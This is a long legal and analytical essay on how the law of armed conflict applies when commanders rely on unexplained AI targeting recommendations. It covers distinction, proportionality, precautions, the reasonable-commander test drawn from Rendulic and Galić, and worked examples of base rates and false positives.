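# AI Targeting Recommendations and the Commander's Judgement: What the Law Requires When the System Gives No Reasons

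## The decision, the machine's answer and the rules that apply

Armed forces use decision-support systems to help them find targets. These systems take in drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and other intelligence, and they propose, rank or describe possible targets for a human, who then decides. Many newer systems use machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, and they may give answers without reasons. The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, leaves the decision to attack, and responsibility for it, with people. The difficult question is how far a person may rely on an answer that comes without reasons.

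Suppose that an officer with authority to approve air strikes is looking at a map on a screen. One building, a two-storey house with a walled yard at the edge of a town, has a red outline and the label "military objective: yes". The screen doesn't show any reasons, a score or the intelligence behind the label. An aircraft is within reach, and the officer must approve or refuse the strike.

### From detection to approval

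Many people should already have worked on the house by the time the label reaches the officer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the American targeting process in six phases. The commander of the joint force first issues guidance on priorities, criteria for identifying targets, and who may validate a target or approve the target list. Staff then examine candidate targets and work out which weapons or other means could affect them. The commander decides and assigns forces, a unit plans and carries out the attack, and analysts assess what it achieved.

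The steps that matter most for the house come between the first detection and the approved list. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* calls them nomination, vetting, validation, listing and prioritization. Vetting checks the intelligence behind a nomination, and validation determines whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Under American doctrine, the air, land and maritime commanders nominate targets, and the intelligence staff directs collection and analysis. The civil-military staff advises on civilians and protected sites, and the staff judge advocate, a military lawyer, advises on the law of war.

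How much of this happens depends on the time available. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners already know about, while dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24-hour period, and fits the same work into whatever time there is. If the house came through the deliberate process, the officer can probably open a folder on it and ask the lawyer who reviewed it. But if it was identified as a target twenty minutes ago, the officer's own questions may be most of the vetting it gets.

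AI is now used in the early steps of targeting, on which the later steps build. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue from Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023 that the systems take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer has demonstrated how Palantir's targeting software, Maven Smart System, turns detections into a workflow for commanders. In a video that CNN's Sean Lyngaas describes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (2026), the officer said staff used to do this by hand across eight or nine systems.

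Faster nomination also means more nominations. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), whose main text Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross, cites a former Israeli official who said that analysts had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the system known as Gospel produced 100 in a day. This is one official's claim to a newspaper, but if it is even roughly right, either more people are needed to approve strikes or those who approve them spend far less time on each one.

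A "target" in military doctrine need not be a lawful object of attack. According to the American reservation printed in *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, the alliance's definition of a target covers any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use lethal or non-lethal capability to create an effect. The United States prefers a narrower definition, but that is not the legal test either. The legal term is "military objective", so an officer who sees those words on a screen is being given a legal conclusion.

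### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention, whereas a decision-support system does not carry out strikes. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) trace the consequences of this difference in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. If the software in the example mistakes a family house for a command post, nobody is harmed until the officer believes the label and acts on it. The officer is therefore the safeguard, but an effective one only if able to challenge, correct or disregard what is on the screen.

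The timing of the legal assessment also differs. The user of an autonomous weapon assesses the attack before activating the weapon, so the concern is that circumstances will change while it is operating. An officer who receives a targeting recommendation assesses the attack after seeing the recommendation, and might rely on it instead of making the assessment.

Changing a setting can turn a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode the operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, while in auto-fire mode the system engages by itself. They add that the same result can come about without a change of setting. Operators who are under time pressure and used to trusting automated output over their own reasoning (automation bias) may come to approve whatever the system recommends.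 The system then functions as an autonomous weapon, even though a person still gives approval.

### How a classifier arrives at "yes"

We may assume that the software behind the label is a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories. Decision-support systems date from the 1970s, and the early ones relied on decision trees that people wrote by hand (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). With machine learning, training replaces much of that writing. People collect past examples, such as images of buildings and other intelligence about them, and label each one as a military objective or not. The program begins with numerical settings that give more or less random answers. A training procedure compares those answers with the labels, adjusts the settings to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. Nobody has to write down what makes a building a military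 objective. The trained program reproduces people's labels more or less well, and it may also reproduce their mistakes.

When data on a new building come in, the classifier computes how closely they match the patterns it has learned. The ICRC describes a system that identifies a missile by how closely it resembles the objects labelled "missiles" in the training data. The result is a score, perhaps 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Somebody has chosen a threshold, and the screen shows "yes" for scores above it and "no" for the rest. The same building is therefore labelled a military objective if the threshold is 0.80 but not if it is 0.85. With the threshold at 0.80, the officer would see the same "yes" for this building as for one that scored 0.99. Even if the officer could see the score, it would not by itself be the probability that the label is correct. That probability depends on the system's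 error rates and on what share of the buildings it examines are real military objectives.

Wood and colleagues describe a reported system of roughly this design. Lavender, a database of people that the Israel Defense Forces have used, combines patterns of phone calls, messaging metadata, social-media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score for each person. It ranks people by score and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Gospel does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, so the details warrant some caution. Israel maintains that a human operator approves every strike based on Gospel's output, and has likened that system to a glorified spreadsheet.

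### Why the officer cannot see the reasons

People call such a system a black box. The phrase covers several situations, and what would help the officer in one is useless in another.

The model itself may be hard to interpret. A modern classifier can have millions of numerical settings, and there may be none that stands for "antenna on the roof" or "trucks at night". Even its engineers may be unable to explain why this house scored 0.83. In that case, neither a security clearance nor an extra hour would get the officer a reason.

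In other cases, the information exists but someone withholds it. The supplier may treat the design as a trade secret, or classification rules may keep it from the people who use the product. Wood and colleagues note that many aspects of military systems are classified or only partly public. If the officer wanted to know whether the label rests on one intercepted call or on six months of video, an engineer at the contractor might be able to answer in a minute, if the rules allowed the officer to ask. An armed force can address this when it writes the contract and decides who gets access.

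Some users could find out the basis for a recommendation if they had the time and training. An officer may be able to open the system's score in two clicks but never have learned what it means, or may have forty more buildings to assess before dawn. The ICRC warns that users of complex systems may be willing to engage with an output but unable to. It also points out that slowing down, which the US Army has called "tactical patience", is a recognised way of reducing civilian casualties.

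A single system can have all of these problems at once. The distinction will still matter when someone has to answer for a bad strike, because an armed force that withheld available information from its officers is in a different position from one that bought a machine nobody could explain.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

*Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, contains the fullest treaty statement of the rules that govern the officer's decision.

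Distinction is the basic rule. Article 48 obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Article 52(3) bears directly on the example. If there is doubt whether a house, a school or another normally civilian object is serving military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Article 50(1) contains a similar rule for persons.

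Attacks on objectives that pass that test must also be proportionate. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The commander compares the harm and advantage expected at the time of the decision, and the treaty gives no formula for weighing one against the other.

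The precautions in Article 57 are duties of conduct. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm, and refrain from an attack that would be disproportionate. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. Some states have put their reading of the word on record, including Algeria, which declared that feasibility depends on the circumstances and the information available (reproduced in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*).

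The Protocol is a treaty, so it binds only the states that have joined it. There were 175 in June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. These states are still bound by the 1949 Conventions and by customary law, the unwritten law that arises from what states generally do because they regard it as obligatory. The American Branch of the International Law Association (ILA American Branch, 2016) finds that all states widely apply the Protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities as custom, including in civil wars, though experts still dispute the scope of some definitions. So an American or Israeli officer must observe distinction, proportionality and precautions, but a lawyer advising that officer cannot simply quote an article of the Protocol.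 The lawyer has to check whether custom includes each detail, such as the presumption about houses, and in what form.

### What the label leaves open

Against these rules, the words on the officer's screen turn out to cover rather little.

| Question about the house | Article | What "military objective: yes" contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Does it contribute effectively to military action? | 52(2) | A proposed answer, as of the date of the data |
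| Would its destruction now offer a definite military advantage? | 52(2) | Little, since this turns on the commander's current plans |
| Does it enjoy special protection, for instance as a medical unit? | 57(2)(a)(i) | Nothing, unless the developers built in that check |
| What civilian harm should one expect, and would it be excessive? | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Nothing |
| Would another weapon or another hour reduce the harm? | 57(2)(a)(ii) | Nothing |
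| Do circumstances permit a warning? | 57(2)(c) | Nothing |
| Would a different objective give a similar advantage with less danger to civilians? | 57(3) | Nothing |
| Has anything changed since approval? | 57(2)(b) | Nothing, unless the system updates the label |

Suppose the label is right and an enemy signals unit is working on the upper floor, with two families living below. The screen would show "yes" whether the families were at home or had left the week before, although the strike might be lawful in one case and unlawful in the other. The officer has to find out about the families from another source. Even on the one matter the label addresses, the ICRC considers that relying on a single system's output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess the available information from all sources.

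The label still has some value. Commanders have always acted on reports from people they could not cross-examine, and a good classifier might be right more often than a tired analyst. But official policy relies heavily on the person who receives the report. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the human operator and the chain of command. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but leaves open what is appropriate. The legal test is whether a reasonable commander with the information then available could have decided as this officer did. The officer can gather information about the families, the choice of weapon and the timing, and weigh it. But the officer has only the machine's one-word label to indicate whether the house is a military objective, and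 cannot find out what the label is based on. This leaves open whether an approval given on that basis can be a judgement about the house or only an acceptance of the label.

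## What the law requires of a commander's judgement

Lawyers derive the "reasonable commander" test from a 1948 Nuremberg judgment, statements governments made when they joined Additional Protocol I, and the case law of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The phrase does not appear in the Protocol itself. The test is whether the commander honestly believed the target was lawful, whether that belief rested on the information available at the time, and whether a reasonable person in the same position could have held it. Authorities disagree on whether an honest belief must also be reasonable, and nobody has settled how much doubt a commander may have and still attack.

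### Rendulic in Finnmark

In the autumn of 1944 Lothar Rendulic commanded the German Twentieth Mountain Army, spread between central Finland and the Arctic coast. On 3 September Finland made peace with the Soviet Union and gave the German troops fourteen days to leave, which was impossible. Two of his three corps had to fight their way out, with about 1,000 kilometres of very poor roads between them and the Norwegian border. In October Germany recalled his four best divisions, and he lost about half his strength. The Soviet troops pursuing him could enter Norway by land or put men ashore from ships behind his lines. He knew little about their intentions, because cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible.

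Rendulic ordered a scorched-earth retreat through Finnmark, Norway's northernmost province. His troops removed the inhabitants, except those who evaded them, and destroyed the houses, bridges, roads, ports and communication lines. The damage was still visible three years later. The Soviet army never followed him in the strength he had expected.

An American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried him with other generals in what became known as the Hostages case, because most of the charges concerned the killing of hostages and other civilians in reprisals. The charge over Finnmark was wanton destruction. Article 23(g) of the Hague Regulations of 1907 allowed an army to destroy enemy property only if the necessities of war urgently required it. The judges accepted that, in hindsight, one could well conclude that no such necessity had existed, but they declined to decide the point. The United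 Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) records that they asked instead whether he had acted "within the limits of honest judgment" in the conditions of the time. They found that he could honestly have thought the destruction urgently necessary, so they acquitted him on that charge, but they convicted him on others. The evidence in *The Hostages Trial* included his order of September 1943 to execute fifty hostages for every German killed.

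Under what lawyers now call the "Rendulic rule", a court judges a commander's decision on the facts as they appeared at the time, not on what came to light afterwards. The tribunal cited little authority for the rule, but states have since adopted the idea. In Additional Protocol I, they tied the definition of a military objective to the circumstances "ruling at the time", and proportionality to the harm an attack "may be expected" to cause. Armed forces also teach the rule to their officers.

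The acquittal gives a commander only limited protection. Rendulic destroyed property in a province that his troops had largely emptied, and the rule he was charged under had an express exception for military necessity. The same judges held that necessity does not excuse breaking a rule without such an exception. Bones and Hatlehol (2024), in *The Inclusion of Finnmark's Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage*, argue that the tribunal did not consider all the available information. They also point out that the International Military Tribunal had taken a different view of the same events when it convicted Alfred Jodl, Rendulic's superior, 500 days earlier.

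The judges considered the facts available to Rendulic as well as his sincerity. They held that a faulty conclusion was not criminal if the facts "would justify the action" once the commander had considered all the factors and possibilities. They then reviewed those facts, including the Soviet routes and ships and Rendulic's own losses. It is hard to see how they could have acquitted him if he had sincerely feared an invasion but had no such facts to support that fear.

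### What information counts as available

The tribunal was much harder on generals who pleaded ignorance. Reports of mass killings had reached the headquarters of several defendants. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission, the judges held that a commanding general must find out what is in the reports sent to him, and must ask for more if they are inadequate "on their face". A general who fails to do so breaches his duty and cannot use the resulting ignorance as a defence.

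This ruling concerned generals who governed occupied territory where crimes were committed, so it applies to an air strike only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close. A label that comes without reasons, a score or sources is a report with an obvious gap. An officer who had time to ask about that gap and did not could hardly use it as a defence later.

Several states have put on record what they take "available" to mean. Australia declared, in a text reproduced in the Verdragenbank, that commanders have to decide on the basis of their assessment of the information from all sources available to them at the relevant time. The United Kingdom's statement of 1998 is almost the same but uses the words "reasonably available". Governments made these declarations mainly to protect commanders from being judged in hindsight. But "all sources" also means that if there is drone video of the house,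 or a patrol drove past it that morning, the officer has to take that into account as well as the label.

AI makes it harder to say what information was available. Suppose the label rests on an intercepted call whose transcript the officer could have opened in a minute. A court would probably treat the transcript as available even if the officer never opened it. If classification rules kept it from the officer, it was available to others in the same armed force but not to the person deciding. The Australian declaration covers everyone responsible for planning, deciding upon or executing an attack, so an intelligence analyst who could read the transcript may have had to act on it even if the officer could not. The duty to verify governs how far the officer must go in looking for further information.

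### The reasonably well-informed person

From September 1992 to August 1994, Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo, and his troops shelled and sniped at the city's civilians. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted him in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003). The trial judges tested proportionality by asking whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

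The test of a commander's judgement compares the actual commander with an imaginary one who has the same reports, the same time to decide and the same enemy nearby, and who makes sensible use of the reports. A commander who overlooked a line about families in the building therefore cannot argue that the imaginary commander would have overlooked it too.

The judges applied a similar test to distinction. An attacker may target a person only if it is reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and with the information available, that the person is a combatant. Clothing, activity, age and sex may help show whether someone is a civilian. The judges were discussing people, but the same reasoning applies to a building whose use is in doubt.

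The judges also assessed attacks by the harm expected rather than the harm that resulted. The tribunal's own summary, ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), notes that they relied on Germany's declaration that decisions should not be judged in hindsight. This did not always help the defence. The judges found that one shelling, when planned, had clearly been expected to cause excessive civilian harm, even though half its victims were soldiers.

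Before an attack, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. At a criminal trial afterwards, however, the prosecution has to show that a reasonable person could not have believed that the victim was a combatant. Because the accused gets the benefit of the doubt, an acquittal does not prove that the strike was lawful.

### Whether an honest belief is enough

Under the *Galić* test, a commander may not attack on a sincere belief that no reasonable person could hold. The American position is less clear. The Pentagon's current *Law of War Manual* requires commanders to decide in good faith and to have an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective. What is reasonable depends on the circumstances, and commanders may not attack on "mere speculation".

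Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, finds this confusing. In a post for the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series from West Point's Lieber Institute, he points out that good faith normally refers to what a person actually believes, while reasonableness refers to facts that would justify the belief. He imagines a commander who attacks the wrong target in good faith, on evidence that would have persuaded no reasonable commander. Corn thinks the Manual leaves it uncertain whether that commander has violated the law of armed conflict, whether a resulting death would be manslaughter under American military law, or whether good faith excuses everything. The ban on speculation suggests that a commander needs some objective basis, but the drafters could have avoided the problem by writing "reasonable".

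Corn's example raises two separate questions, whether the attack broke the rules on targeting and whether the commander committed a crime. An honest mistake of fact may matter a great deal to criminal guilt, since serious crimes usually require a guilty mind, but it is much less persuasive as a reason to call the attack lawful. If sincerity were enough to make an attack lawful, the most gullible commander would have the widest freedom to attack. Corn reports that he and his critics disagree about how precisely one can define the information a commander needs, but that they all believe objective facts must justify an attack.

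The law is probably best read as requiring a commander's belief to be honest and within the range of beliefs that reasonable commanders could hold. That range may be wide. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocols, discussing proportionality, allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement", which they should exercise with common sense and good faith. Two competent officers could look at the same video of the house and disagree without either breaking the law.

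A test of honesty alone would be close to useless for decision-support systems, because automation bias produces honest beliefs. An officer who has used a system for six months without hearing of a mistake may sincerely believe that its next recommendation is right, so the test would measure how much the officer trusts the software.

### The presumption about houses

Under the rules on doubt in Articles 50(1) and 52(3) of the Protocol, the officer starts by presuming that the two-storey house with the walled yard is civilian until there is good enough reason to think otherwise. The presumption does not cover every object, so a commander who is unsure about a concrete bunker cannot rely on it.

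Neither article specifies how much doubt is needed to trigger the presumption, and most of the dispute about the rule is over that threshold. If any doubt were enough, hardly any house could be a target, since commanders are rarely free of doubt. If only serious doubt counts, the presumption protects far fewer people.

The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, used to reject the presumption. The Pentagon denied in the first version of its Manual, published in 2015, that customary law contained one for persons or objects. The drafters feared that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows. They also thought it could encourage defenders to stop separating military objectives from civilians, as Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts recall in another Lieber Institute post. Other experts disagreed strongly, and one called the American position a "clear error", according to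 the Lieber Institute.

On 11 July 2023 the Pentagon's general counsel, Caroline Krass, issued a revised text that requires commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The text gives houses as an example. An American officer must therefore start from the same presumption as an officer from a state that has joined the Protocol, though the American requirement rests on the Pentagon's own reading of the law. Another Lieber Institute commentary cautions that other parts of the US government may not share that reading.

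Under the Protocol, the presumption applies where there is doubt, while under the Manual it is the starting point for a good-faith assessment and contrary information can displace it. Suppose the officer has some information that the house is a command post but is still uneasy. A strict reader of Article 52(3) would say that doubt remains and the house is off limits. A reader of the Manual might say that the available information, weighed in good faith, indicates a military objective. An article in Lawfare argues that one cannot understand the effect of the 2023 change without looking at how commanders may overcome the presumption.

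Corn doubts that the revision will change much in practice. He writes that when he was an intelligence officer, commanders did not simply assume that targets were legitimate. That may be true, but those commanders were not yet receiving dozens of ready-made nominations from software. A commander who would never have approved a strike without any evidence might well approve one based only on a label from the software.

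The 2023 wording still appears to be in place, but policy has moved in the other direction. Rose and Allam reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon had gutted its programme for reducing civilian harm, that American forces had since killed hundreds of noncombatants, and that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration (*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). The cuts do not alter the legal presumption.

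### How certain a commander must be

No treaty sets a percentage for how certain a commander must be. The Manual expressly rejects any "fixed standard of evidence or proof", and *Galić* requires only that the belief be reasonable. In its declaration on the Protocol, the United Kingdom said that the rule on persons whose status is in doubt applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information. President Obama's 2013 guidance on counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities was much stricter, but it was policy, not law. It required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no noncombatants would be killed or injured.

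Corn objects that a presumption means little unless people know what it takes to rebut it. He compares it to telling jurors to presume that a defendant is innocent, which would be almost useless without also telling them how strong the evidence must be to convict. In earlier work, he argued that the amount of information a commander needs should depend on the operational context. His critics reply that "reasonable" is as clear as the law can get.

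There are good reasons to let the standard vary with the circumstances. According to the Manual, the relevant circumstances may include the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage expected. A patrol under fire from an upstairs window has seconds to decide, with muzzle flashes as its evidence. If the house is quiet and an aircraft can stay overhead for another two hours, an officer can reasonably be expected to know much more before approving a strike.

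The last factor on that list is troubling, though, because destroying a command post brings a large military advantage only if the house is a command post. An officer who lets the importance of the supposed target make up for weak evidence is assuming the very thing the evidence has failed to establish.

A fixed percentage would also have problems. If an armed force required 90 per cent certainty, its estimates were accurate, and a hundred targets only just met the standard, about ten of them would not be military objectives. A government that published such a figure would be disclosing how much risk of error it was prepared to accept, which may be one reason why governments state the standard in words.

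A classifier needs a threshold, and whoever sets it fixes part of the standard of certainty in advance for every house the system examines, including houses where a reasonable commander would have wanted much more certainty. Because the score is not a probability, even that person may not know what degree of certainty the threshold represents.

### Dorsey on proportionality and numbers

If the house is a military objective, the officer still has to decide whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI, Jessica Dorsey argues that this is a qualitative judgement and that numerical tools tend to take its place. She starts from the standard, which requires commanders to do what a trained and competent commander would do in similar conditions, and to weigh military advantage against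 harm to people. The two have no common unit. The answer depends on context, on reading ambiguous information and on moral reasoning, so a formula fixed in advance cannot supply it.

Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the United States and some of its allies have used. Staff estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, and if the estimate is below the cut-off, the strike may go ahead without approval from a higher level. The cut-off has ranged from zero to thirty in different American operations. Dorsey also cites an Israeli operator who told the magazine *+972* that forces in Gaza could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two without special permission, even if the strike would kill twenty civilians. The operator said that proportionality "did not exist" in practice.

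Such a number can influence the commander even if nobody treats it as law. Dorsey attributes this to anchoring bias, people's tendency to stay close to the first figure they hear. If software predicts four civilian deaths while staff are choosing a weapon, the commander who decides later may settle on a figure near four even when new information points to a different number. Dorsey expects AI to make this worse because it produces more estimates, faster, and presents them as optimised. She also fears that commanders who repeatedly accept such results will lose the ability to make the assessment without them.

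Commanders used quantitative estimates of civilian harm long before AI. American forces have worked for decades with methods that combine a weapon's effects, the type of building and the number of people likely to be nearby. One reply is therefore that it would be odd to blame AI for the practice. Dorsey accepts this history. In her account, decades of cut-offs and estimates have already taught armed forces to treat proportionality as a calculation, and AI extends the habit.

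A better reply is that the law requires a forecast. An officer cannot judge whether the expected harm is excessive without estimating it, which means estimating, for example, how many people are asleep in a house at three in the morning. A sound estimate is likely to be better than a tired officer's guess, and refusing to look at one would be hard to reconcile with the duty to use the available information. Defenders of the cut-off values can add that these values were meant to determine who had to approve a strike, not whether it was lawful. A low cut-off sends more cases to senior officers and may well save lives. Dorsey concedes that AI tools can improve awareness of a situation and even help to prevent violations.

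These replies answer any general objection to numbers, but not the narrower worry that people will treat an estimate of civilian deaths as a judgement that those deaths are acceptable. Even a good estimate that four civilians are likely to die does not settle whether those deaths are acceptable, because that depends on the particular objective and the circumstances that day. Four deaths may be acceptable in a strike on an enemy headquarters directing an attack, but not in one on a storeroom of old radios. The common models also often omit secondary explosions and the longer-term effects of losing infrastructure such as a water main. Dorsey argues mainly from doctrine and research on cognitive bias, so it remains uncertain how often commanders confuse the estimate with the judgement. The mistake is easy to make on the fortieth strike of the night, however, and a cut-off printed beside the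 estimate makes it easier.

### What the officer can say about the house

Suppose the officer has only the label and approves the strike. If asked later what they believed, the officer might honestly answer, "I believed that the system had marked the house as a military objective, and that the system is usually right." That is a belief about the software. It may lead to a belief about the house, just as trust in a good scout may lead to a belief about what is over the hill, but the officer must have actually formed that second belief. An officer who had no view about the house and approved the strike because the outline was red had no "honest and genuine belief" to defend.

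The officer had one word on a screen. Whether more information was available depends on whether there was recent video, an analyst on duty or a folder on the house, and whether there was time to consult any of them. If the aircraft could have waited half an hour, the officer would have difficulty claiming to have used the information from all sources. If enemy fire from the house was killing soldiers in the next street, the officer might have had no time to inquire further, but the gunfire would have been evidence in addition to the label.

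The approval is most open to challenge on whether it was reasonable. The building is a house, so the officer had to presume that it was civilian, and the label was the only evidence against that presumption. The officer might argue that a label from a tested system is more than speculation, and that could be true. A reasonable commander would rely on a scout who had been right about nearly every house so far, but not on one whose record was unknown. Whether it was reasonable to rely on the label therefore depends largely on how often the system's positive labels are correct for houses like this one, which the officer was never told.

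## How much a yes-or-no answer tells the commander

How often a system's "yes" is correct depends on how accurate the system is and how many military objectives there are in the town it examines. Software that examines thousands of civilian buildings will mark some of them by mistake, and if the town has few military objectives, the mistakes can easily outnumber them.

### The same label in two towns

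The figure the officer needs is the positive predictive value, the share of "yes" answers that are correct. It depends on the detection rate *d* (the share of real military objectives that the system marks), the false-positive rate *f* (the share of civilian buildings that it wrongly marks) and the base rate *b* (the share of real military objectives among all the buildings it examines):

positive predictive value = (*d* × *b*) ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

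The part before the division sign represents the correct "yes" answers, and the part after it represents all of them, right and wrong.

The figures that follow are invented. Suppose the system examines 10,000 buildings in and around a town, and 200 of them are military objectives. It marks 180 of the military objectives (90 per cent) and 98 of the 9,800 civilian buildings (1 per cent). The map then shows 278 red outlines, of which about 65 per cent mark military objectives.

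Now suppose the same system, with the same error rates, examines a town of the same size with only 20 military objectives. It finds 18 of them and wrongly marks about 100 civilian buildings, so only about 15 per cent of its "yes" answers are right. In a town with no military objectives, it would still mark about 100 buildings. The officer looking at the house with the walled yard would see the same outline and the same words in all three towns.

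A false-positive rate of 1 per cent means that the system wrongly labels 1 per cent of civilian buildings as military objectives. A town can have so many civilian buildings that these errors outnumber its real objectives, so far more than one in a hundred of the buildings labelled as objectives can be civilian.

Doing the same calculation in odds shows how much the label contributes. In the first town, the odds that a building picked at random is a military objective are 1 to 49. The system is 90 times as likely to give a "yes" for a military objective as for a civilian building (90 per cent against 1 per cent), so a "yes" multiplies the odds by 90, raising them to 90 to 49. In the second town, the odds start at 1 to 499 and rise to 90 to 499. The label is equally strong evidence in both towns, but a "yes" in the second is much less likely to be correct because military objectives are rarer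 there.

Nobody outside the armed forces can do this calculation for a real system. According to *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, neither the Pentagon nor allied militaries publish the details needed to assess the validity of such predictions.

### Ten per cent of what?

Press reports about Lavender, the Israeli database that scores people, show why it matters what a percentage refers to. According to Fortune (2024), which cites the magazine *+972* and its partner Local Call, the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and its list of potential targets reached as many as 37,000 people at one point. *+972* also reported an error rate of about 10 per cent and, according to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, claims the Israeli military considered that rate tolerable.

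That figure has at least two readings. Common Dreams, a news site, presents it as the share of flagged people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing, which would mean that 90 per cent of the "yes" answers were correct. Barmettler (2024), in *When AI kills*, a post on his personal website, treats it as a detection error rate and points out that if only 1 per cent of the population were legitimate targets, the vast majority of the people flagged would be civilians. If the system then flagged 90 per cent of the legitimate targets and 10 per cent of everyone else, about 8 per cent of its "yes" answers would be correct.

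The reported length of the list favours the first reading. Gaza had more than two million inhabitants, so a false-positive rate of 10 per cent would have put some 200,000 people on the list by mistake, several times the 37,000 reported. Even on the first reading, about 3,700 people were on the list wrongly, if both figures applied to the same list. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) argues more generally that a low margin of error still puts thousands of civilian lives at risk when targets are produced at an unprecedented rate.

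All of this comes from anonymous sources. The Israeli military denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes and said its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of targets, according to an article archived by the AI Incident Database.

Whether an answer is "correct" also depends on what someone has decided counts as a match. The data used to train Lavender reportedly included some civil defence workers, and a system that learns from such examples may mark a rescue worker and still be correct by its own measure. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of these systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and looks for ways to reduce false positives at each stage. An error rate for classification alone would not cover an overly broad category or a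 strike on the right person's old address.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppliers often quote a system's accuracy, which is the share of all its answers, both "yes" and "no", that are correct. In the first invented town, the system correctly classifies 180 military and 9,702 civilian buildings, so its accuracy is 98.8 per cent. In the second town, its accuracy is slightly higher, at 99.0 per cent, but only 15 per cent of its "yes" answers are correct.

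Nearly all of that accuracy comes from correct "no" answers about civilian buildings. A program that always answered "no" would be 98 per cent accurate in the first town and 99.8 per cent accurate in the second, but would never find a target. An officer about to approve a strike is dealing only with a "yes", so the accuracy figure is of little help.

### Whoever sets the threshold

The false-positive rate is partly a matter of choice. Raising the score a building needs for a "yes" makes the system mark fewer military objectives and fewer other buildings. Suppose that in the first town a higher threshold lowers the detection rate to 60 per cent and the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent. The system now gives 120 correct "yes" answers and about 10 wrong ones, so about 92 per cent are right. It also misses 80 military objectives, up from 20.

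| | First town | Second town | First town, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military objectives among 10,000 buildings | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Correct "yes" answers | 180 | 18 | 120 |
| Wrong "yes" answers | 98 | about 100 | about 10 |
| Share of "yes" answers that are correct | 65% | 15% | 92% |
| Military objectives missed | 20 | 2 | 80 |
| Accuracy over all buildings | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.1% |

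The stricter setting is not obviously the right one, because some of the extra 60 objectives it misses may be rocket stores or command posts, and people may die if those are left alone. But the looser setting, which finds those 60, also marks 88 more civilian buildings. Whoever sets the threshold decides whether that trade-off is acceptable before the commander sees anything. That person may be an engineer at the contractor, trying to get a good test result.

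Loosening the threshold can also produce more targets without any new intelligence. In the example, going from the stricter setting to the looser one raises the number of "yes" answers from 130 to 278. A headquarters that wanted more nominations could get them this way overnight, and the officer's screen would look the same except for the additional red outlines.

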